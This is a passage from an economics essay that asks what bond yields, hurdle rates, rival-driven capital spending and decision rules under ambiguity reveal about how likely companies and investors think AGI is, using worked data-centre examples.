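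To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. In the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, random dates produced a result as strong as the real falls in yields only about 4% of the time (p = 0.039, after a correction for testing many bonds at once). With 30 days on each side, the p-value was 0.132, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

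Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows. The pattern held when they dropped any single date and when they controlled for economic surprises and market volatility, but it lost statistical significance when they removed certain groups of two or three dates.

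So investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted. In a simple model with γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that comes to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and their model's assumptions implausible, and turn to other explanations.

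One possible explanation for lower yields is close to Chen's. If AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets, those who hold safe bonds may expect to be poorer even as the economy grows, and so save more. Another is that AI enriches people who already save much of their income, and their extra savings push rates down. A third is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the cost of insuring against an American default did not follow the same pattern as yields.

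These explanations affect the data centre's implied probability differently. If bond investors expect AI to make them poorer, and the same people own the company's shares, w is above 1 and the 11.8% overstates the belief. If rates fell because wealthy savers expect to be richer, w could be below 1 and the 11.8% would understate it. Share prices don't help distinguish between the explanations, since neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's stock moved consistently around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi also point out that none of the explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise after disappointing models. They suspect that even those models were mildly good news, because forecasts of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly on average around their releases.

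*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different measure, the real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and some economists credit AI. But in the three days around each AI release, the paper's four estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total. AI news therefore does not explain the rise, unless investors learn about AI mostly at other times. Christensen and Rudebusch chose their AI dates in the same way as Andrews and Farboodi, so their result is only partly independent confirmation.

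### From the market's price to the company's decision

No one sells the ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives, and no other traded asset pays on AGI alone. Nvidia's shares would do well if AGI arrived, but also if ordinary demand for cloud computing stayed strong. Suppose an AI share trades at 100, and would be worth 200 with AGI, 120 with strong demand but no AGI, and 50 with weak demand and no AGI, all discounted at the safe rate. That price is consistent with a risk-neutral probability of AGI of zero and a 71% chance of strong demand without AGI. It is also consistent with a 33% probability of AGI and no chance of strong demand without it, or with any probability of AGI in between. Market prices therefore leave q uncertain, even before any adjustment for w.

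Governments have occasionally sold bonds that come closer to the missing ticket. France once issued bonds whose payments depended on the growth of the whole economy. *The Risk-free Rate and the Risk-adjusted Growth Rate* (Panageas, 2026) uses them to measure a growth rate that already includes investors' price for risk. A bond that paid only if AGI arrived would likewise give q directly, but an analyst would still need w to get from q to investors' beliefs.

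Many companies also approve a project only if its expected return meets a minimum, called a hurdle rate, which they often set well above the return that shareholders and lenders require. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995), by James Poterba and Lawrence Summers, found an average hurdle rate of 12.2% after inflation at large American companies, more than shareholders had earned on average over the previous half-century. *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), by Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber, used rates that managers mentioned on conference calls and found that companies adjust them only partly when the cost of capital changes, so the gap between these rates and the cost of capital widened as the cost of capital fell.

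Suppose the company that owns the data centre requires an annual return five percentage points higher than the market does, and all the earnings arrive in year five. The company then values the 400 at 313 and the 60 at 47, which raises the break-even q from 11.8% to 19.9%. The real-world probability is 11.0% if w is 2 and 33% if w is one half. When w is 2, the high hurdle and the insurance motive nearly cancel out, so an analyst who ignored both would get 11.8%, which is almost right, but only by luck.

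The adjustment is right only if managers apply the hurdle and believe their own forecasts. Some companies may set a high hurdle because they know that staff exaggerate the earnings of projects they propose. If the true figures were 313 and 47, the hurdle would only correct the exaggeration, and a company that built would still have to believe the probability was 19.9%. But a board that considered AI too important to miss might waive the hurdle, and its decision to build would then imply a probability of no more than the original 11.8%, before any adjustment for w.

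## How much of the spending is a response to rivals?

The company in the example decided alone whether to build its data centre, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle watch one another, and each may spend more because the others do. A company may take its rivals' spending as evidence that AI will be profitable, and so change its belief without any new information of its own. It may also spend more without changing its belief, either because its managers don't want to be the only ones to make a mistake or because its rivals' data centres change what it stands to gain or lose.

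### Learning from rivals' choices

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person infers the first person's tip, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone to A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and does the same. All 100 end up at A, although their combined tips make it almost certain that B is better.

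Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analysed a yes-or-no version of the problem. They define an informational cascade as a situation in which someone's action no longer depends on her private information.

Suppose five companies decide in turn whether to build, and building has a 50% chance of paying off. Each company has done private research that is right 70% of the time. It can see what earlier companies decided, but not their research, and it tosses a coin if the odds look even. The table shows a case in which the first two companies build.

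| Company | Would it build if its own research were bad? | Chance that building pays, judged from the decisions so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | No | 70% |
| Second | Half the time | 75% |
| Third | Yes | 75% |
| Fourth | Yes | 75% |
| Fifth | Yes | 75% |

The second company's decision adds little because it may have had favorable research or just won the coin toss. The third company therefore starts from 75%. Unfavorable research of its own would lower that to 57%, which is better than even, so it builds whatever its research shows. The fourth and fifth companies know this, learn nothing from the third, and build too. An outsider who mistook the five decisions for five independent favorable findings would put the chance of success at 98.6% instead of 75%. With research this accurate, the chance that the companies eventually settle on the wrong choice is about one in four by Bikhchandani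 and colleagues' formula.

Cascades are also fragile. If a public report as reliable as one company's research were unfavorable, the chance of success would fall to 57%, and the next company whose own research was unfavorable would stay out. Spending could then stop suddenly. The companies would never have had much evidence for a strong belief in AI, but an outsider might think they had lost one.

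Real capital budgets probably contain more information than this, because companies choose how much to spend and can change their plans every quarter. Bustamante and Frésard (2017), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, model two firms that choose in turn how much capacity to add. The second firm infers what the first one knows from the amount it invests and combines this with its own information. Its spending therefore reveals something new, but also repeats part of what the first firm's spending had revealed. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, also notes that learning from others can pool information efficiently as well as block it.

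### Managers who prefer to be wrong together

A failed data centre does less damage to a chief executive's reputation if her rivals' data centres failed too. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers who worry about their reputations in the job market may copy others despite having good information of their own. They argue that able managers tend to receive similar information because they are seeing something real, so agreeing with others makes a manager look able. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that managers in the same model can herd even without this similarity, except in special cases.

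Suppose AGI doesn't arrive and the data centre loses 40. Shareholders blame the chief executive for the whole loss if she built alone, but for only 10 of it if her rivals built too. If she gets full credit for a success in either case, the probability of AGI at which she breaks even is 11.8% when she builds alone and 10/310, or 3.2%, when her rivals also build. An outsider who ignored her concern for her reputation would infer a much stronger belief in AGI than she needs to justify building. This reputational motive is probably weaker at Meta, where the founder controls the votes and has little reason to worry about future job prospects.

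### When rivals change the payoff

Rivals can also affect the company's profits. Economists call two firms' investments strategic complements if one firm's investment raises the other's gain from investing, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain.

Suppose that a company that stays out while its rivals build will lose 200 if AGI arrives, because the rivals will take over much of its existing business. The loss could be larger still if most of the market went to one winner. With this threat, the company breaks even when

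300p − 40(1 − p) = −200p, so 540p = 40, and p = 40/540 = 7.4%.

The left side is what the company expects to gain by building, and the right side is what it expects to lose by staying out. The company now builds at any probability above 7.4%, instead of 11.8%, even though the data centre and the company's belief are unchanged.

Now suppose two companies both put the probability of AGI at 10%. Building is worth 0.1 × 300 − 0.9 × 40, or −6, to each. If one expects the other to stay out, it will stay out too and lose nothing. If it expects the other to build, staying out is worth −20, so it will build and accept the −6. Two companies with the same belief can therefore spend 200 in total or nothing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Both would be better off if neither built. Sarma and colleagues warned of this sort of motive when they said that companies may invest because they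 fear falling behind.

Rivals can also make building less attractive. Suppose they take customers from the company's new data centre, leaving it worth only 250 with AGI and 40 without it. If staying out costs nothing, the break-even probability rises to 60/210, or 28.6%. If staying out still costs 200 with AGI, it is 60/410, or 14.6%. Rivalry therefore lowers the probability of AGI that an outsider can infer from the spending, but only if the fear of being left behind has a larger effect than the loss of customers to rivals.

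### How responses multiply

When companies respond to one another's spending, a small change in belief can have a large effect. Suppose good news about AI makes each of five companies want to spend 10 more, and each also adds 0.6 for every unit of its rivals' average spending. Each adds 6 because the others have added 10, then 3.6 because the others have added 6, and so on. The total for each company is

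10 + 6 + 3.6 + 2.16 + … = 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25.

Only 10 of the 25 comes from how the company interpreted the news. The result depends heavily on the size of the response to rivals, which is negative if companies build less when their rivals build more.

| Response per unit of rivals' average spending | Extra spending caused by news worth 10 | News needed to explain extra spending of 25 |
|---|---|---|
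| −0.3 | 7.7 | 32.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 17.5 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 |

If only one of the five companies becomes more optimistic, by enough to spend 10 more before responding to its rivals, the group's total spending still rises by 25 when the response is 0.6. That company spends about 12 of the increase, and the other four spend the remaining 13 even though they haven't changed their minds about AI.

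### Common news or imitation?

The 0.6 is invented, and an analyst can't estimate the real figure just by checking whether the companies' budgets rise together. Each company would spend 25 more if the news was worth 10 and the response was 0.6, if the news was worth 15 and the response was 0.4, or if the news was worth 25 and the companies ignored one another.

In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Charles Manski began with the observation that members of a group tend to behave alike. They may influence one another, or they may face the same circumstances. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), Manski had given the name "reflection problem" to the difficulty of telling these explanations apart. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors would have the same difficulty telling whether a man's reflection follows his movements or causes them.

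An analyst could separate the two explanations with an event that changes one company's spending but not the others' own reasons to spend. Microsoft's October guidance is a possible example. It fell by $5 billion because outside suppliers of computing capacity were running late. If Amazon, Alphabet and Meta responded to rivals at a rate of 0.6, and the delays did not affect them directly, each would have cut spending by about $1.7 billion. But Alphabet's and Meta's guidance ranges are each $10 billion wide, so a cut that small would probably not be detectable.

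Even a much larger delay would test only some of the reasons for following a rival. Companies that knew why Microsoft had cut its spending would learn nothing about AI from the cut, so they would ignore it even if they usually treated Microsoft's spending as evidence. As Bustamante and Frésard explain, a test for learning requires a change in one firm's spending that comes from information other firms lack but would find useful.

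Another approach is to study executives whose peers were chosen at random. Shue's *Executive Networks and Firm Policies* uses peer groups to which future executives were randomly assigned, starting with the class of 1949, which rules out like-minded people choosing the same group. Bustamante and Frésard cite this work as evidence that firms invest more alike when their executives have social ties. The hyperscalers' executives were not randomly assigned to their companies, so this method can't be applied to them directly.

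### Evidence from other industries

Bustamante and Frésard use differences between cities to test whether firms learn from their competitors. For example, a furniture maker in Austin might have a competitor in Boston. Boston firms in unrelated industries, such as optical equipment, tend to raise or cut investment at the same time as the Boston furniture maker, perhaps because they hear the same local news. Bustamante and Frésard use those unrelated firms to predict the Boston furniture maker's investment, then test whether the Austin firm responds to the predicted part. If it does, it is probably learning from its competitor, because it is unlikely to have heard the Boston news itself.

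The data cover 6,592 public firms from 1996 to 2011, excluding finance and utilities. On average, a firm's yearly capital spending equalled 36% of its fixed assets. When the predicted investment of a firm's competitors rose by one standard deviation, its own spending rate rose by 3.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the average. An ordinary regression gives 4.6 points, but it can count firms' responses to the same news as imitation.

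Imitation could explain much less of the 4.6 than the estimate of 3.7 implies, because that estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 6.7. The evidence that some effect exists is stronger. When Bustamante and Frésard replaced the real competitors with random firms from the same cities in unrelated industries, the average effect across 1,000 trials was almost exactly zero. The version published in 2021 also finds that firms' investments rise together in a large majority of sectors.

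Bustamante and Frésard think the firms were mainly learning from one another. Younger firms and those with more volatile share prices, which probably had less reliable information, responded more strongly to their peers' investment. The response was no stronger at firms that appeared to judge their chief executives against competitors, where one would expect reputation to matter most. Firms also invested more when their peers did in markets where one firm's investment seemed to lower the return on another's, so the idea that investments raise each other's returns can't fully explain the response.

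In the study, firms responded more in concentrated markets, which suggests a stronger response among the hyperscalers, since only a few companies run very large clouds. But firms smaller than their competitors raised investment by about 10 percentage points, while larger firms showed no significant response. If the same pattern holds for AI, Oracle is more likely to respond to Amazon's spending than Amazon is to Oracle's. The study's estimates can't replace the 0.6 in the example, because they measure the response per standard deviation and the data end long before the AI boom.

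A strong rival may also discourage investment, and each hyperscaler faces several. *Information, Competition, and Investment Sensitivity to Peer Stock Prices* (Ozoguz, Rebello and Wardlaw, 2018) finds that firms usually invest more when their peers' average share price is high, but less when the high prices belong to industry leaders or especially threatening competitors.

Firms can overinvest at the same time without copying each other. Bustamante and Frésard cite research in which firms overreact to a shared opportunity because they neglect how competition will reduce their profits. If the hyperscalers are making this mistake, they are less optimistic about AI than their spending suggests.

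### What the hyperscalers did and said

In October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all kept their spending plans for the year, even though growth had slowed in important parts of Alphabet's and Amazon's businesses and all three companies' share prices had fallen, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day. With about two months of the year left and many chips and buildings already on order, the companies could not easily have cut much, so their decisions are not strong evidence that each was reluctant to cut before its rivals did.

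The timing of announcements is weak evidence of who is following whom. Large companies report their results at about the same time each quarter, so their guidance would often change together even if each planned independently. A company that raises its guidance two days after a rival has probably been planning the increase for weeks. The dates on which companies ordered chips and signed leases would be better evidence, but companies mostly disclose these commitments as quarterly totals.

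In public, executives mostly attribute the spending to demand from their own customers. Amazon's chief executive cited expected cloud growth, and Meta warned that Muse, its new AI app, needs enormous computing power. But executives who were copying rivals would have little reason to admit it. Demand and rivalry are also hard to separate, because a customer who can't get enough computing power from Amazon may go to Microsoft. When executives say that underinvesting is the greater risk, they could mean either losing customers or missing AGI.

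Google's search business provides clearer evidence of rivalry. Google's chief business officer admitted that searches in AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of its search engine, bring in less money than regular searches. Google may accept this because it would otherwise lose users to chatbots, whether or not AGI arrives.

In the running example, suppose a company that stays out loses 200 if AGI arrives and 20 if it does not. Building and staying out are then equally good when 500p = 20(1 − p), or p ≈ 3.8%. The data centre itself would lose 40 without AGI, so if staying out would lose more than that, the company will build even if it is certain that AGI will never come.

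### Why didn't Apple follow?

Apple is a useful comparison because it is also a rich technology company and saw the same AI news and spending by rivals. It spent only about $13 billion on property and equipment in its 2025 fiscal year, while Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined $416 billion in 2025.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how deeply companies had adopted AI, based on their annual reports. Since 2023, every member of the "Magnificent Seven" group of large technology companies except Apple has received the top score. But the score measures how companies describe their use of AI, and a company can use AI heavily without building data centres. Across the whole sample, the paper found no significant link between AI adoption and capital spending.

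Apple's restraint shows that large technology companies don't automatically copy one another, but Apple may think AGI just as likely as the hyperscalers do. Apple has no large cloud business, so it would have less use for a data centre if AGI did not arrive. Suppose that without AGI the data centre would be worth 20 to Apple, instead of 60. With AGI, suppose staying out would cost Apple only 50, instead of 200, because it could buy AI from others for its phones. Its break-even probability is then 80/430, or 18.6%, compared with 7.4% for the cloud company. If both companies put the probability of AGI at 12%, only the cloud company will build.

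### How many forecasts are there?

The agreement of five large companies is weaker evidence about AI than observers often assume, because observers picked those five for their heavy spending. Yu and colleagues studied more than 500 firms, including 76 technology companies, and found that the surge in technology companies' capital spending was limited to fewer than half a dozen firms. Any inference from spending to belief in AGI should also count the companies that had much of the same news but did not spend on that scale.

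The five also rely on some of the same customers. If Anthropic has overestimated its growth, for example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft may all have built too much.

A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. If n equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of c between each pair, their average is as accurate as that of n/[1 + (n − 1)c] independent forecasts. If each company's budget accurately reflected its belief, five budgets would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent forecasts if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and about 1.5 if the correlation were 0.6. Nobody has measured the correlation for the hyperscalers, and we can't infer it from the similarity of their budgets, because companies with quite different beliefs may spend similar amounts to keep up with one another.

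## What if executives cannot put one probability on AGI?

Every calculation so far has assigned each decision-maker a single probability of AGI. Executives rarely state one when they defend their spending. They compare two mistakes, building too much and building too little, and argue that building too little would be worse. An executive could make this argument with a precise forecast or with none.

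### Which mistake do executives fear?

During Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked whether the large cloud companies might be overbuilt by the following year. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, did not mention AGI in his reply. He said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and that if Alphabet did overinvest, the equipment would last a long time and the company could use it elsewhere in its business.

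Alphabet's capex was $13 billion in that quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $51.4 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. A surplus would now be much harder to absorb, so Pichai's reassurance from 2024 does not necessarily apply to today's spending.

In the September 2025 podcast interview *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025), Meta's founder and chief executive said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He described a hypothetical case in which superintelligence, or AI that outperforms humans, was possible in three years but a company had built for five. That company, he said, would be out of position for the most important technology in history. The three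 years were an assumption in his example, not a forecast. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that he also thought a collapse in AI investment was "definitely a possibility".

A year later Zuckerberg described one such commitment by Meta. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that at the end of 2025 the company was about to commit "$100 billion, $200 billion" although "we haven't seen the models yet". Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, recalled that it was "not clear at all" that the effort would work, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief repeatedly warned Zuckerberg that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

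These doubts were about whether Meta could build a good model, not whether anyone will build AGI. Zuckerberg and Wang also told the story on the day Meta released the model, when they had reason to think the bet had succeeded. Executives whose bets fail are probably less keen to recall how unsure they were.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears the opposite mistake. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he had ruled out buying $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027, though part of him wondered whether revenue would keep growing tenfold each year. In the full interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic must reserve data centres a year or two ahead. If it bought $1 trillion of computing and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

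### Building for more than the expected demand

Economists have a standard model of this problem, named after a newspaper seller who must order the day's papers before she knows how many customers will come. Suppose each paper she runs short costs her c_u in lost profit, and each unsold paper costs her c_o. One more paper is worth ordering as long as the chance that she will sell it, times c_u, exceeds the chance that she will not, times c_o. She therefore stops at the quantity Q where

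P(demand ≤ Q) = c_u/(c_u + c_o).

If running one paper short costs nine times as much as having one left over, the right side is 9/10. She orders the 90th percentile of her demand forecast, which is enough to meet demand on nine days out of ten. That is well above the demand she expects on a typical day, so she expects to have papers left over on most days.

The same forecast can justify very different amounts of computing. In the invented forecast below, demand is equally likely to be above or below 100 and has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 55 and 182.

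| Cost of a missing unit compared with an idle one | Percentile of demand | Capacity built |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10th | 46 |
| One third | 25th | 67 |
| Equal | 50th | 100 |
| Three times | 75th | 150 |
| Nine times | 90th | 216 |

The companies in the first and last rows have the same beliefs about demand, and they choose different capacities only because a mistake would cost them different amounts. An outsider who treated capacity as a forecast of typical demand would wrongly conclude that the company in the last row expected more than four times as much demand as the company in the first.

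The same rule gives the break-even probability for the invented data centre. Not having the data centre costs 300 if AGI arrives, and having it costs 40 if AGI does not, so the critical percentile is 300/340, or 88.2%. The company builds if it thinks the chance of no AGI is below 88.2%, or equivalently that the chance of AGI is above 11.8%.

Zuckerberg's comparison works the same way, but he gave a dollar figure only for misspending. If misspending would cost Meta $200 billion and being late would cost it $1 trillion, building quickly makes sense when the chance of early superintelligence is above 200/1,200, or 16.7%. If being late would cost $2 trillion, the threshold falls to 9.1%.

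Amodei considers buying too much computing a worse mistake than buying too little, so he buys for a low percentile of demand. Yet he told Patel that he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. He declined to bet on Anthropic's revenue reaching $100 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $81 billion by the end of October. An outsider who treated Anthropic's purchases in February as its forecast would have guessed too low.

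Building for the 90th percentile of demand makes sense for a hyperscaler if a missing dollar of equipment costs it nine times as much as an idle one. If growing demand will use up any surplus within a year, an idle dollar of equipment costs about 40 cents at the 15% return and 25% depreciation that Wachter and Wachter assume. A missing dollar of equipment would then have to lose the company $3.60 of profit, after subtracting the cost of owning it. Ordinary cloud sales earn far less than that. Google Cloud's operating income in the third quarter was about $44 billion at an annual rate, less than a quarter of what Alphabet plans to spend on capex this year alone. A company that builds for the 90th percentile must therefore expect either that a shortage would do lasting damage, such as sending customers to a rival for good, or that equipment will become vastly more profitable.

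Alphabet's recent shortages also fit poorly with Pichai's remark. A company that builds for the 90th percentile should run short about one year in ten. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, said in October 2026 that the company was still "capacity constrained" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Demand may have exceeded Alphabet's forecasts, suppliers may have held it back, or Alphabet may never have aimed as high as Pichai's words suggest. Porat defended building early by saying that "by the time you need it, it's too late". That is true for any company that must order before it knows demand, whatever it thinks about AGI.

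### Risk and ambiguity

The newspaper seller knows from experience how often she sells 50 papers or 100, but executives have no past cases of AGI arriving from which to estimate its probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which one can work out the probabilities, as an insurer does for house fires, and "uncertainty" for cases in which one cannot. Economists now often call the second case ambiguity. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) cites a later definition by Larry Epstein and Tan Wang, in which information is "too imprecise to be summarized adequately by probabilities".

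Knight's distinction lost influence for some decades because Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage had shown how to measure a person's probabilities from their behaviour, according to *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014). If a board's choices always reveal a probability, it hardly matters whether the board could have worked one out.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that don't fit any single probability. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, which suggests they think the second has fewer than 50 red balls. But they also prefer the first urn when betting on black, which suggests they think the second has fewer than 50 black balls. Both can't be true, because the second urn holds 100 balls. Ellsberg found that many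 people kept to their choices after thinking about the conflict.

A board could behave the same way about AGI. Suppose it prefers a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of winning to a ticket that pays if AGI arrives by 2035, and prefers a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of winning to one that pays if AGI doesn't arrive by then. If a dollar is worth the same to the board in every case, its choices imply a probability below 20% that AGI arrives by 2035 and below 70% that it doesn't. These probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to less than 90%. But the choices make sense if the board thinks the chance of AGI could be anywhere from 10% to 40% and judges each ticket by its worst case.

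### Rules for choosing without a single probability

**Maxmin expected utility.** Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised a worst-case decision rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker has a set of probabilities, calculates each option's expected utility under each of them, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. *Market Making with Model Uncertainty* (2015) summarises the theory and notes that anyone whose choices satisfy six axioms acts as if she had one particular set of probabilities. Identifying that set requires a much fuller record of choices than a few capital budgets provide.

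In the running example, again assuming that a company that stays out loses 200 to its rivals if AGI arrives, building is worth 340p − 40 and staying out is worth −200p. If the board thinks p lies between 1% and 50% and chooses the option with the better worst case, the company builds, because building is worth −36.6 at worst (at 1%) and staying out is worth −100 at worst (at 50%). If the range is 1% to 10%, the worst case for building is still −36.6, but the worst case for staying out is −20, so the company stays out.

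The two options have their worst cases at opposite ends of the range. In general, the company builds if

340 × lowest probability + 200 × highest probability > 40.

One decision therefore limits a combination of two unknown numbers. A board that cannot rule out a zero probability of AGI will build if the highest probability it considers plausible is above 20%.

**Smooth ambiguity.** A maxmin board judges each option only by its worst case, however far-fetched. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, also accounts for how plausible the board finds each probability. The board calculates the expected result under each probability, then averages those results, giving extra weight to the bad ones.

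In the data centre example without the 200 loss, a board might think the right probability is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The expected results are −36.6 and 130, which average 46.7, so a board indifferent to ambiguity builds. In a simple version of the rule, a board that gives expected losses three times the weight of expected gains gets (130 − 3 × 36.6)/2 = 10.1 and also builds. With a weight of four, it gets −8.2 and does not build. An outsider would need to know this weight as well as the board's beliefs to predict its decision.

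**Inertia.** In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Truman Bewley assumed that people abandon their current plan only for something that is better under every probability they take seriously. With the 200 loss, building beats staying out only when p is above 7.4%. A board with a range of 1% to 50% can't say which is better, so it keeps its existing plan and builds the data centre only if it is already in the budget. Two boards with identical beliefs can spend different amounts for years because their budgets started out different.

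Savage's 1951 **minimax regret** rule uses no probabilities. For each option, the board works out how much worse off it could be than if it had known the future, and it picks the option where this maximum regret is smallest. If it builds and AGI doesn't arrive, its regret is the 40 it loses. If it stays out and AGI arrives, its regret is 500, because it loses 200 and misses a gain of 300. The board therefore builds. It would still build without the 200 loss, because the comparison would be 40 against 300.

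This is close to how Pichai and Zuckerberg talk, and if they followed the rule literally, an outsider could infer nothing about how likely they think AGI is. But someone who followed the rule everywhere would buy any lottery ticket with a big enough prize. The rule can also make a choice depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose the company could also bet against AI, gaining 600 if AGI does not arrive and losing 2,000 if it does. The largest regret is then 640 for building, 600 for staying out and 2,300 for the bet. The company rejects the bet, but having that option makes it stay out when it would otherwise have built. An executive who compares two mistakes has probably also made a rough, unstated judgement that AGI is likely enough to be worth discussing.

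The table applies the rules to the data centre with the 200 loss.

| Rule | Range of 1% to 10% | Range of 1% to 50% | What building reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the middle of the range | Stays out | Builds | The middle is above 7.4% |
| Maxmin | Stays out | Builds | 340 × lowest + 200 × highest is above 40 |
| Inertia, data centre not in the budget | Stays out | Stays out | The lowest probability is above 7.4% |
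| Inertia, data centre in the budget | Builds | Builds | The highest probability is at least 7.4% |
| Minimax regret | Builds | Builds | Nothing about the probability |

### Does ambiguity raise or lower spending?

A board that dislikes ambiguity will spend less if staying out is safe. Without the 200 loss, staying out is worth zero whatever happens, and a maxmin board builds only if its lowest probability is above 11.8%. A board that put the probability of AGI somewhere between 10% and 60% would therefore not build. An outsider who assumed the board had a single probability would conclude that it thought AGI less than 11.8% likely, when it thinks the probability could be as high as 60%.

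If a company with a single probability of AGI built the first data centre but not the second, that probability was between 11.8% and 18.9%. If a maxmin board with no threat from rivals made the same choice, only its lowest probability has to fall in that range, and its highest could be anything up to 100%.

When staying out is dangerous, the payoffs of both options depend on whether AGI arrives, and ambiguity counts more against the option whose payoffs differ more. Building yields 300 if AGI arrives and −40 if it doesn't, a difference of 340. Staying out yields −200 if AGI arrives and 0 if it doesn't, a difference of 200. Ambiguity therefore still discourages building, though by less than before. A company that puts AGI at exactly 8% builds. A maxmin board with a range of 1% to 15%, which has the same midpoint, stays out because its worst case is −36.6 for building and −30 for staying out.

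The effect reverses once staying out would cost more than 340 with AGI. Suppose it would cost 500. At exactly 4.5%, building is worth −24.7 and staying out −22.5, so the company stays out. If the board instead thinks the probability is between zero and 9%, the worst cases are −40 for building and −45 for staying out, so a cautious company builds. Not knowing the probability makes it spend more. Zuckerberg's fear of being out of position for the most important technology in history would have this effect if he thinks being late would cost Meta more than the difference between a good and a bad outcome for its data centres.

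A wide range of probabilities is therefore not evidence of optimism or caution unless we know what the company would lose by waiting. Ordinary risk aversion is different because it requires only one probability, and it makes a company care about how much its results vary around the average.

### Do managers think in ranges?

Most business surveys ask managers for a single probability, so they can't show whether managers have one. Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty is More Than Risk*, let executives at German manufacturers give either one probability or an interval when asked how likely their sales were to grow in the next quarter. Over five years, 76% of the firms chose an interval at least once.

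That figure shows that ranges are common among firms, but not that most managers usually think in ranges. If a firm answered 20 quarterly surveys and had only a 7% chance of choosing an interval each time, it would have a 76% chance of doing so at least once. But next quarter's sales are among the easiest things for a manager to forecast, so managers who sometimes can't give a single figure for them would probably find it harder to give one for AGI.

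People might also give a range just to finish a tedious question quickly. *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) proposes a test based on choices instead. A person divides her stake between a bet on an event and a bet against it, and the experimenter varies the odds. Someone with a single probability of 20% puts everything on the event when the odds imply less than 20% and everything against it when they imply more. A maxmin person with a range of 10% to 30% splits her stake whenever the odds fall within that range, so the odds at which she starts and stops splitting reveal it. In Schmidt's experiment, participants treated stock exchange events and other players' choices in a game as almost as ambiguous as Ellsberg's urn. This suggests that ambiguity also arises outside urn experiments, although the study did not test boards deciding on data centres.

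Whether managers dislike ambiguity seems to depend on the odds. In *Hopes and Fears* (1999), W. Kip Viscusi and Harrell Chesson asked 266 business owners and managers about risks from climate change. They preferred a known probability of loss to an ambiguous one with the same average when a loss was unlikely, but their preference reversed once the probability passed about 50%. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) attributes this pattern to fear at low probabilities and hope at high ones. It also mentions an experiment by Joanna Ho, Robin Keller and Pamela Keltyka on managers' investment decisions.

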